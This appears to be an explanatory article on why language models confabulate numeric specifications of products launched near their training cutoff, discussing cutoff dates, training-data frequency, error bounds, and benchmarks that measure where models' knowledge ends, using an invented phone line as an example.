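# How language models handle numeric attributes of products released near their training cutoff

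## Training cutoffs, new products and numeric attributes

A large language model, the kind of program that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask these models about numeric attributes of products they might buy, such as the battery capacity of a phone, the price of a laptop or the core count of a processor. If a product is older and thousands of web pages describe it, the figure usually appears many times in the model's training text. If it went on sale shortly before the developer stopped collecting that text, or some time after, the text contains little or nothing about it, yet the model often answers with a figure that looks just as exact.

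Most papers call this behaviour hallucination, a word that also covers several other faults. The more precise term is confabulation, which means stating a specific answer unsupported by anything the model learned.

### How a fact gets into a model

Training starts with a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a figure such as 4,600 may take up more than one. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the probability was 1%, the penalty is about 4.6; if it was 50%, the penalty is about 0.7.

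A language model picks up facts from its training text, without anyone entering them one at a time. Suppose that many pages in the data say a certain phone has a battery of 4,600 mAh (milliampere-hours, the usual unit of battery charge). To predict those pages well, the model has to give "4,600" a high probability after the phone's name and the word "battery", and training moves the parameters toward values that do this. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It has a tendency to continue certain sentences in certain ways, rather than a table of phones and capacities. For a phone that the data never mention, it still calculates a probability for every possible next token in the same way.

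*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines when a model possesses a fact. Let P(a|q) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a to a question q. The model possesses the fact if at least one wording of the question raises P(a|q) above a chosen threshold. If some wordings succeed and others fail, the fact is "prompt-sensitive". If every wording fails although people know the answer, the fact is "model-specific unknown knowledge". The battery capacity of a phone released last month belongs in that last class. The battery capacity of a phone mentioned on only a handful of training pages may well be prompt-sensitive, though this is an inference, since the survey defines its classes for knowledge in general and not for products.

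A model's parameters do not change after training ends. Anthropic, which develops Claude, put a snapshot date in the identifiers of its 2025 models, such as September 29, 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the late-2025 edition of its *Models overview*, a guide for software developers, Anthropic states that versions with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. If a product's price is cut a week after training ends, the developer must train a new model or give the old one the information in some other way.

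### What stands between the base model and the user

Almost everyone who asks a language model about a phone is using a model that has been post-trained. Anthropic (2026) writes in its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets to acquire language, then underwent substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. A base model, which has only been pretrained, may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often do the same. Post-training makes the model answer, and can also make it decline to answer.

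A model can know more facts without inventing fewer. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. The test covered facts in general, so it doesn't measure the error rate for product specifications.

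Developers also place a system prompt, which contains instructions and information, before each conversation. It can include facts newer than the training data. The November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists several Claude models that appeared after Opus 5's training data ended, and describes events of June 2026 that Claude has information about "only from this notice".

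System prompts can contain rules about numbers too. Under the September 2026 text in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Claude must flag any specific figure it cannot verify, and must say it does not know if it has no real basis for one. The Opus 5 prompt is stricter about over-the-counter children's medicines. If a parent asks for a dose and Claude cannot find the label by searching, it may not give a number from memory. These instructions show what Anthropic wants rather than how often the models comply. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published texts apply only to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and developers who use the company's programming interface get none of these prompts.

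A search tool is a separate program that the model can call before it answers. The model writes a query, and the program runs it and adds the results to the conversation for the model to use. The model's parameters do not change, so the next conversation starts without the information. OpenAI's *Models* lists web search among the tools for all four models it compares. However, users can switch search off in Claude's apps, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. The same model may therefore look up a phone's weight for one person and answer from memory for another.

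### Two cutoff dates

A model's training data cutoff is the date of the latest material used to train it. Its reliable knowledge cutoff is the date, usually earlier but occasionally the same, through which the developer describes its knowledge as extensive and dependable. The distinction comes from Anthropic, which gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

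A six-month gap between the two dates is relatively long. An October 2025 comparison table from Anthropic shows gaps of one and two months for older models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* puts the dates three months apart, and its *Claude Opus 5* gives the same date for both.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 month |
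| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | none |

Many pages give only one cutoff date for a model, and they do not always give the same one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison table in *Claude Opus 5* lists February 2025 under "Knowledge cutoff", while Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. Someone asking about a phone released in April 2025 would conclude from the help article that the model's training data probably included information about it, but from the table that it probably did not.

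The current edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a single cutoff date, June 2026, for all four of the company's latest models and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two dates behind it. The hub's October 2026 summaries of two of those models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, give no cutoff date.

OpenAI does not make the distinction and publishes one "knowledge cutoff" per model, precise to the day, such as April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The December 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Compare models* lists May 18, 2026 for the most capable model and June 1, 2026 for the everyday model. Such exact dates appear to mark the end of data collection, but OpenAI includes nothing beside them about how well each model knows the final months. Google also gives one date. For an older model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's *Gemini models* lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a latest update in November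 2025, so its training was already missing ten months of product launches when that version came out.

Developers give each of these dates for a model as a whole. Some researchers instead measure where a model's knowledge of one source or subject ends, and call that point its effective cutoff.

### An invented phone line

The Orrin phones used as examples here are invented, and every figure below is fictional. Real products would make awkward examples because each model has a different cutoff and each phone has a different launch date.

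| Phone | Launch, relative to the training data cutoff | Battery capacity | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin 7 | 14 months before | 4,600 mAh | $799 |
| Orrin 8 | 6 weeks before | 4,850 mAh | $849 |
| Orrin 9 | 4 months after | 5,200 mAh | $899 |

The training data contains more than a year of reviews, shop listings and forum threads about the Orrin 7. The Orrin 8 is a near-cutoff product, released in the last months before the cutoff, so the data contains only a little about it. The Orrin 9 is a post-cutoff product, and the data contains nothing about it except perhaps rumours.

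With Sonnet 4.5's dates, counted from the end of July 2025, the Orrin 7 would have come out in May 2024, the Orrin 8 in mid-June 2025 and the Orrin 9 at the end of November 2025. The Orrin 8 falls between the two cutoffs, so a careful reader of the documentation would have been warned about it. With Opus 5's dates, there would be no such warning, because the Orrin 8 would have launched in mid-April 2026, before both cutoffs. The training data would still hold only six weeks of writing about the phone after it went on sale.

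### Figures that stay and figures that move

Some numeric attributes are fixed when a product launches. The figures for the Orrin 7's weight and its factory battery capacity of 4,600 mAh, for example, are still correct three years later. If the model learned one of these figures correctly, that figure will not become outdated. Makers sometimes sell different versions under one name, in which case there is more than one right answer.

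Unlike its weight or battery capacity, a phone's price changes after launch. Shops discount it, and the maker often cuts the price when a successor arrives. The Orrin 7's launch price will always be $799, but that may be the wrong answer to "what does it cost?" within months. No model can know today's price from training alone, however well it learned the old one. Training data are also less consistent for prices than for batteries, since they mix launch prices with sale prices, currencies and storage sizes. A wrong price is therefore weaker evidence of confabulation than a wrong weight.

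### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

Suppose the maker cuts the price of the Orrin 7 when the Orrin 9 appears, and a model without search still answers $799. The model learned this figure correctly, but it is now outdated. If someone asks for the battery capacity of the Orrin 9 and the model answers 5,000 mAh, a figure that no page in its training data gave for that phone, the figure is confabulated. If the model instead answers 4,850 mAh, the battery capacity of the Orrin 8, it has attached a real figure to the wrong product.

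In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain why the outdated figure differs from the other two. They judge factuality against the world, and hallucination against the model's training data and its input. For example, a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. If a model describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore as known for its unique collections, they call this extrinsic hallucination, because the output is not consistent with the training data. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, as when a search returns 5,200 mAh for the Orrin 9 and the model answers 5,000 mAh.

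The old price of the Orrin 7 corresponds to the Tokyo answer, and the made-up battery figure to the bookstore. A real figure attached to the wrong product is harder to classify, because the number is in the training data, but only for the Orrin 8. The claim about the Orrin 9 has no support, so by the definition it is also an extrinsic hallucination, although Bang and colleagues do not discuss such a case. If a leak before the cutoff gave the Orrin 9 a 5,000 mAh battery and the model repeats it, the answer is false, but Bang and colleagues do not count output as hallucinated when any part of the training data supports it. Conversely, a model with no data on the Orrin 9's battery may produce the correct figure, 5,200 mAh, by chance.

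According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. Both models accept up to a million tokens at once, as the October edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* confirms for Fable 5.1. Someone who assumed that the new model had the old one's specifications would therefore get its capacity right and its price wrong. Fable 5.2 could not have learned its own price from training, since its stated cutoff is June 2026. The Opus 5 system prompt has Claude respond to questions about what Anthropic's products cost by saying that it does not know and pointing to the company's support site.

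The remedy also depends on the kind of error. Bang and colleagues note that declining to answer prevents hallucinated content but adds no knowledge, while giving the model outside information can correct the facts. A model that declined whenever it had no basis for a figure would stop inventing a battery figure for the Orrin 9. It might still quote $799 for the Orrin 7, because it has a strong basis for that number, and only a newer source would show that the price had changed.

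## What the training data holds about a newly launched product

The Orrin 8 went on sale six weeks before the training data cutoff, so the model could in principle have learned that the device's battery holds 4,850 mAh. Whether it did depends on how many pages in the data gave that figure and how often a figure must appear in the data before a model can reproduce it.

### Text accumulates after launch

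On launch day a phone has a specification page, a press release and some shop listings. Reviews follow within days or weeks. Long-term tests, repair guides, second-hand listings and a full encyclopedia entry take months. Many comparisons are with the phone's successor, so they appear only when that comes out. If the training cutoff is six weeks after launch, the data contains almost none of this later material.

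The closest measurement of this delay comes from Wikipedia rather than from product pages. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in most training sets. The model saw the releases in chronological order, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers saved copies of it at different points in the sequence and tested how well each predicted the names in recently changed passages of Wikipedia. The copy that did best on a given month's changes was often one trained on years of later crawls, rather than the one saved just after that month's crawl. This happened even when the researchers never fed the model an old crawl again.

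Li and colleagues conclude that the model could pick up these facts from later crawls, possibly because Common Crawl captures Wikipedia pages with a delay. Later copies of the model had also trained on more text, which may explain part of the gain. The test covered names, not numbers, but the results fit the idea that training data that ends shortly after an event contains only a small part of what people will eventually write about it.

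### Measuring an effective cutoff

The age of the text matters as well as the amount. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. They estimated it without access to the training data, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, where the penalty is the negative logarithm described earlier. It is 2 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1%.

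Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, and a model trained on the March 2020 version of an article should predict that version a little better than the others. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, although the low point is sometimes broad, in which case the cutoff is better treated as a period than as a date.

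For some models, the method returned the date their documentation suggests. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity dropped sharply at March 2020. The newer RedPajamas models trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier. FalconRW trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, with everything from wikipedia.org removed. Its perplexity still had a low point around January 2020 because other websites carry copies of Wikipedia articles.

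The result held for large and small models, and for samples of as few as 100 articles. The researchers also tested *New York Times* articles, grouped by month of publication. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected. A news article has a single version, so no older copies shifted the estimate earlier.

### Old pages in new crawls

To find out why RedPajamas matched 2019, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared each with every monthly version of the article. If a document differed from its closest version by less than 20% of its characters, they counted it toward that version's month. In the RedPajamas data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest around the months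 that supplied most of the copies.

One cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, misses many repeats. The researchers found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and some that were identical. One check on this explanation is to compare two versions of Pythia, one trained on the original Pile, which contains three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the other on a deduplicated Pile. The second version lost the sharp low point at March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web had more influence.

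The other cause is that adding recent web crawls to a training set also adds a good deal of old text. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains pages as the crawler found them that year, but many of those pages hold text that is years old, including copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.

These models date from 2021 to 2024, but the conditions persist. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used web crawls from March 2024 to June 2025. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest had been crawled before, though their pages may have changed since. The researchers continued training six models on these crawls, all with original training data that ended before the crawls began. Five of the six improved on questions about events from before their original cutoff, which the researchers attribute mainly to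 old pages in the new crawls.

Unlike an old encyclopedia article, the Orrin 8's specification page has no outdated version to compete with the correct one. Outdated text affects the model indirectly, through pages that existed before the phone did, such as the maker's product list, buying guides and the encyclopedia entry on the Orrin series. If most copies of these pages in the data predate the launch, most of them present the Orrin 7 as the current model.

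How developers filter and deduplicate probably matters more. Öncel and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset that favors educational pages over commercial ones. A filter like that would discard many shop listings, the pages most likely to give a battery capacity. The larger dataset behind it, FineWeb, keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates within a single crawl but does not remove duplicates across crawls, because its makers found that this lowered data quality. If forty shops copy one specification sheet in the same month, only a few copies may remain after deduplication, while a sheet crawled in ten different months may remain in the data ten times. The Orrin 7 could have passed through about a dozen crawls before the cutoff, and the Orrin 8 through one or two. This is an inference from FineWeb's published procedure, and the largest developers do not say how they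 process their own data.

### The last months before the cutoff

A few studies have tracked how accuracy changes with the age of an event. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on forecasting-style questions, such as what range President Biden's approval rating would fall in on a certain day. For each model, it compared accuracy on questions from the 20 months before release with accuracy on questions from up to 80 months before. Where the difference was significant, models usually did better on the older questions, and the advantage tended to grow with the questions' age. Accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden drop near release.

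Zhu and colleagues used each model's release date as its cutoff, which weakens this as evidence of thinning. Training data usually ends months before release, so the most recent group includes questions about events the model could not have read about. The gradual decline over earlier years is harder to explain this way, though answering a forecasting question takes judgment as well as recall.

A recent page is not necessarily about something recent. They also had another model, GPT-4o, classify about 500 samples of newly dated text from Wikipedia and the BBC. It classed nearly 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical, since a new article can be about, for example, the history of India. It classed about 92% of the BBC text as recent.

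*TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of notable world events, shows fairly steady accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a marked drop for 2023 to 2025. The models it covers have cutoffs between 2023 and August 2024, so the last group again mixes events from before and after the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models' knowledge falls off at more than one point. None of these results isolates the final six weeks or six months before a cutoff, the period that matters for the Orrin 8. It is reasonable to expect that models know less about that period, but how much less is not known.

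### How often a fact has to appear

In early work on frequency, Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model answered questions about a person or thing more accurately when more training documents mentioned it, as Smith, Shock and colleagues recount in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). Mallen and colleagues found that models could answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects, and needed retrieved text for long-tail entities, which rarely appear in the training data.

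Smith and colleagues went on to combine frequency with model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They could not count how often each topic appeared in the training data, so they used the number of published works on it as a stand-in. For 16 models of known size, the following formula explained about 60% of the variation in scores:

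quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In this fit, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having roughly 1,600 times more works on the topic. Even so, size did not make up for a topic's rarity. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters, 30 times as many as DeepSeek's, to score 0.90 on the rarer topic.

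Smith and colleagues found a wide middle range between reliable recall and complete invention, in which models named a real paper but got its year, journal or co-authors wrong. A phone released near the training cutoff could plausibly fall in that range. A model might recall that the Orrin 8 exists and has a larger battery than the Orrin 7, but not the battery's capacity. However, the study did not test numerical quantities, and Smith and colleagues note that it is correlational.

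To test how repetition affects whether a model learns a fact, researchers have to control how often the fact appears in training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that "Arqous" is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They had a language model write a few hundred short, varied documents about each fact, mixed these into the training text at chosen rates, and trained models with 360 million parameters from scratch. They then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions. In English, accuracy was 34% for facts that had never appeared, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It rose quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000 exposures.

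These counts do not carry over directly to a commercial model. A much larger model would probably need fewer exposures, but a thousand mentions are a far smaller share of a training set of trillions of tokens. Producing "4,850" unprompted is also harder than picking it from four options. The shape of the curve is more useful than the counts because it is steepest at low counts, where a near-cutoff product is likely to be. A few dozen more pages could noticeably improve how well a model knows the Orrin 8, while barely affecting how well it knows the Orrin 7.

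An exposure also has to state the fact for the model to learn it. Gaber and colleagues suspect that earlier studies made learning look slower than it is because they counted every page that mentioned a subject, including pages that did not state the fact. Such a count would include a review that praises the Orrin 8's battery life without giving its capacity, although the model can't learn the capacity from that review.

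Pages in another language may not help much either. When the researchers trained a model on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth about 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9%. They traced much of the problem to the two languages having separate tokens, and transfer improved greatly when they tied the tokens together. Specifications might therefore transfer better, since a Korean shop may write "4,850 mAh" in the same characters as an American one. But none of the main conditions tested shared numerals, and even the invented names were respelled in each script.

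Language models seem to learn less from a fact repeated in identical wording than from one repeated in different words. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if it had appeared in their pretraining data in several sentence patterns. Copied specification sheets repeat the same pattern, whereas independent reviews supply different ones. According to Gaber and colleagues, one earlier experiment found that as few as five rewordings were enough. A popular phone could get that many in its first week, but an obscure one might never get them.

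A developer can also continue training an existing model on newer text. In tests of this method, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the frequency of a name in the original training data best predicted whether the model would learn updated facts about it. For rare names, the gains were small and short-lived, and the models never learned the facts about some of them. A new product's name may not appear in the original data at all, although "Orrin" would appear there in text about earlier phones.

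### A lower bound from facts seen once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that models of any design have a minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern. Their standard example is a birthday, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person, so a model that hasn't learned the date has to guess.

In their setting, each question c has a set of possible answers, and chance picks one of them as correct, with every answer equally likely and each question independent of the others. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". None of the answers is false, and there is only one way to write each of them. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Writing E for the number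 of wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all answers it gives a probability above 1/E and those answers' actual share of the training distribution. This difference should be small in a base model, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would already have done so.

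The error rate depends on the share of facts seen only once in the training data. That share estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the data, in which case the model has to guess. The estimate comes from an old statistical result that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If 30% of the items in a sample appear only once, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next item will be one that has not appeared at all. The theorem does not imply that a model will get the once-seen facts wrong, since a model could memorise them.

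Kalai and colleagues say informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. By the same reasoning, if 300 of 1,000 new-product figures appear only once, the expected error rate would be at least about 30%, minus some small corrections.

The theorem does not support that conclusion for such a small set. Its singleton rate is the number of figures that appear once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of different figures. If the other 700 figures appear ten times each, there are 7,300 examples, and the singleton rate is 300/7,300, or about 4%. The lower rate makes sense because the theorem assumes that people ask about each product as often as the training data mention it, so most questions are about figures that appear often.

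Even if the singleton rate is 30%, the corrections are small only when N is very large. Suppose a battery capacity can be any multiple of 10 from 3,000 to 6,000 mAh. That gives 301 possible answers, 300 of them wrong, so 2/E is less than 0.01 and whether the corrections are small depends on N.

| Training examples (N) | Figures seen once | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
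|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 2.42 | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 300,000 | 0.118 | 17.5% |
| 100 million | 30 million | 0.015 | 27.9% |

With 1,000 examples, the correction is eight times the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. The bound rises to nearly 30% with 100 million examples. It could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some well-calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate.

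### How well the bound fits products

Product figures are less arbitrary than birthdays. If the Orrin 7 has a 4,600 mAh battery and the Orrin 8 has a 4,850 mAh one, the Orrin 9 is unlikely to have 3,100 mAh. Figures also depend on each other, since two phones with the same processor have the same number of cores. If makers kept the previous battery in 40% of new phones, a model that always repeated the old figure would be right 40% of the time about phones it had never read about. That is far more often than if all answers were equally likely, as the theorem assumes, so the true floor for attributes like these is lower than the formula gives. A weight in grams is probably closer to a birthday, because small design changes alter it unpredictably.

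The theorem treats training examples as independent draws, but forty shop listings may all copy one specification sheet. If the listings are counted separately, the figure is not a singleton, and if most figures are copied this way, the singleton rate falls toward zero and so does the bound. But the model has still been trained on the same text forty times, and the experiments on varied wording suggest that models learn facts poorly from such repetition. If the developer removes the duplicates, the figure becomes a singleton. The rate therefore depends on how the developer cleaned the data as well as on how many people wrote about the product.

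Rumours break the assumption that the training data contain no errors. A phone can attract a year of leaks before launch, and a cutoff six weeks after launch leaves little time for correct figures to outnumber them. Suppose that 40 pages predicted 5,000 mAh for the Orrin 8 and only 25 gave the true 4,850 before the cutoff. A base model that matched these proportions would give the false figure a probability of about 62%. Words such as "leaked" or "expected" would help the model to tell predictions from specifications, but not all pages include them. With a cutoff a year later, there might be a thousand correct pages, and the leaks would hardly matter. This is an inference from how training works, since neither the theorem nor the experiments on frequency cover rumours. Kalai and colleagues note, however, that models reproduce errors in their training data, and that error rates may then exceed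 the theorem's bound.

Shoppers ask about phones that are on sale now, while the training data mostly describe older ones. The share of users' questions that concern unfamiliar products is therefore likely to be higher than an estimate based on the singleton rate.

The singleton rate gives no estimate for the Orrin 9, which launched four months after the cutoff, because the method works only when new questions come from the same source as the training examples. The underlying argument still applies. If all 301 capacities were equally likely, a model that always named one would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and only similarities between phones would improve its chances. It could avoid the error by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues stress that their mathematics does not rule this out, and they attribute models' tendency to guess instead partly to tests that reward guessing.

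## Benchmarks that test how recent a model's knowledge is

Researchers can test how recent a model's knowledge is by asking it about dated facts and finding the date at which its answers begin to fail. Most do this with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers for comparing models. They can't work out a usable error rate from theory alone for a phone launched close to the cutoff.

### Finding the date at which scores drop

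For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them into stories and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. A question qualified only if nobody could have answered it reliably before the news broke. For example, they could ask for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, but not the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday always falls on May 5.

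The researchers prompt each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then scores each answer against the correct one, giving 0, 1 or 2 points, where 1 means partial agreement. Its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. Refusals earn no points, so the researchers count them separately.

To find the cutoff, they put a model's scores in order of date and run an algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into periods with different average scores. It looks for the division with the lowest total cost, where each extra break adds a fixed penalty. A common choice of cost for this purpose is

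cost = Σ (score − mean score of its period)² + β × number of breaks

Suppose a model scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 on six questions in a row. Without a break, the mean is 1 and each score differs from it by 1, so the total error is 6. With a break in the middle, every score equals the mean of its period, so the error is 0 and only the penalty β remains. The algorithm therefore adds the break if β is less than 6. The penalty keeps it from treating every week of low scores as a new cutoff.

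| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46.1% |
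| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 12.6% |

xAI's Grok-4 comes closest to a sharp cutoff. Its score averaged about 1.7 points from 2021 until late 2024, then fell within a few weeks while its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. The drop matches xAI's declared cutoff date. When asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did worse in every respect. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff, and it gave its own cutoff as two years earlier still. After the drop it refused only 32.2% of questions, so it attempted about two-thirds of them even though it knew little about the events and the prompt had told it not to speculate. Google's small Gemma model attempted an even larger share. For someone asking about a new phone, these models are riskier than Claude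 Sonnet 4, which declined almost every question after its last drop.

GPT-4o's self-reported cutoff of October 2023 matched both its declared and measured cutoffs. Claude 3 Opus's self-reported cutoff was 2021, but its declared and measured cutoffs were both August 2023. A shopper therefore can't rely on a self-reported cutoff to tell whether a model's training data covered a product.

Lucky guesses and marking errors can inflate scores on these benchmarks. A guess between two players in a US Open semi-final, for example, is right half the time, and the model that marks the answers can give too much credit. In these ways, one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff. A single correct answer about a new product is therefore weak evidence that information about it was in the model's training data.

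### Partial cutoffs

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Its refusal rate rose across the same periods, from 28.7% to 46.8% to 95.1%. The researchers call a drop like the first one a partial cutoff. They suggest that the developer may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller selection of newer text.

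The *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, which covers more models than the paper, gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Thirteen models from nine developers, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, show a first drop in February 2023 and another later. Nine developers are unlikely to have all finished a first round of training in the same month. The cause may be something the models share, such as harder questions from that month on, or public web data that contains less about later events. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, show no drop in early 2023, so the later questions are answerable.

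A product can launch well before a model's declared cutoff and still fall in a period that the model's knowledge covers less well. A phone released in mid-2023 would be an example for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Scores month by month

The leaderboard also gives an average score for every month from January 2021 to October 2025. These scores show how much some newer models know about news from the last months before their declared cutoffs.

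| Model and declared cutoff | 6 months before | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January 2025 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, August 2025 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 averaged 1.76 for events in 2023 but only about half that for events a month before its cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores began to fall later but then fell faster. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost zero on events from the last four months of its training data. Even for May 2025, its reliable knowledge cutoff, it averaged only 0.14.

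The Orrin 8, launched six weeks before the cutoff, would fall between the table's columns for one and two months. If the pattern for news also held for products, all three models would answer questions about it much less accurately than questions about a phone from the year before. They would probably do worse than the table suggests, because an average of ten news outlets had covered each story in *LLMLagBench*, and few phones get that much coverage in their first weeks.

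Each month has only about 30 questions, so any single figure in the table is imprecise. A low score can also mean that the model declined to answer questions about recent events, even though its training data covered them.

### When knowledge extends past the stated date

Newer measurements sometimes place the end of a model's knowledge later than the developer does. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the month in which a model's knowledge of financial facts ends. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate matches the developer's date. For both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is June 2026, but OpenAI gives April 30 of that year for Astra and February 16, about four months before the estimate, for Sol.

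OpenAI may have used newer text in post-training than in pretraining, but *FinCutBench* doesn't identify which stage a model's knowledge came from. That knowledge may therefore include a phone launched a few weeks after the official cutoff. Researchers who sort products by official cutoff alone would put some products in the wrong group.

*FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Each model first answers every question without any source text to show which answers it already has, so the benchmark does not rely on dates alone.

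### World events, new entities and changing facts

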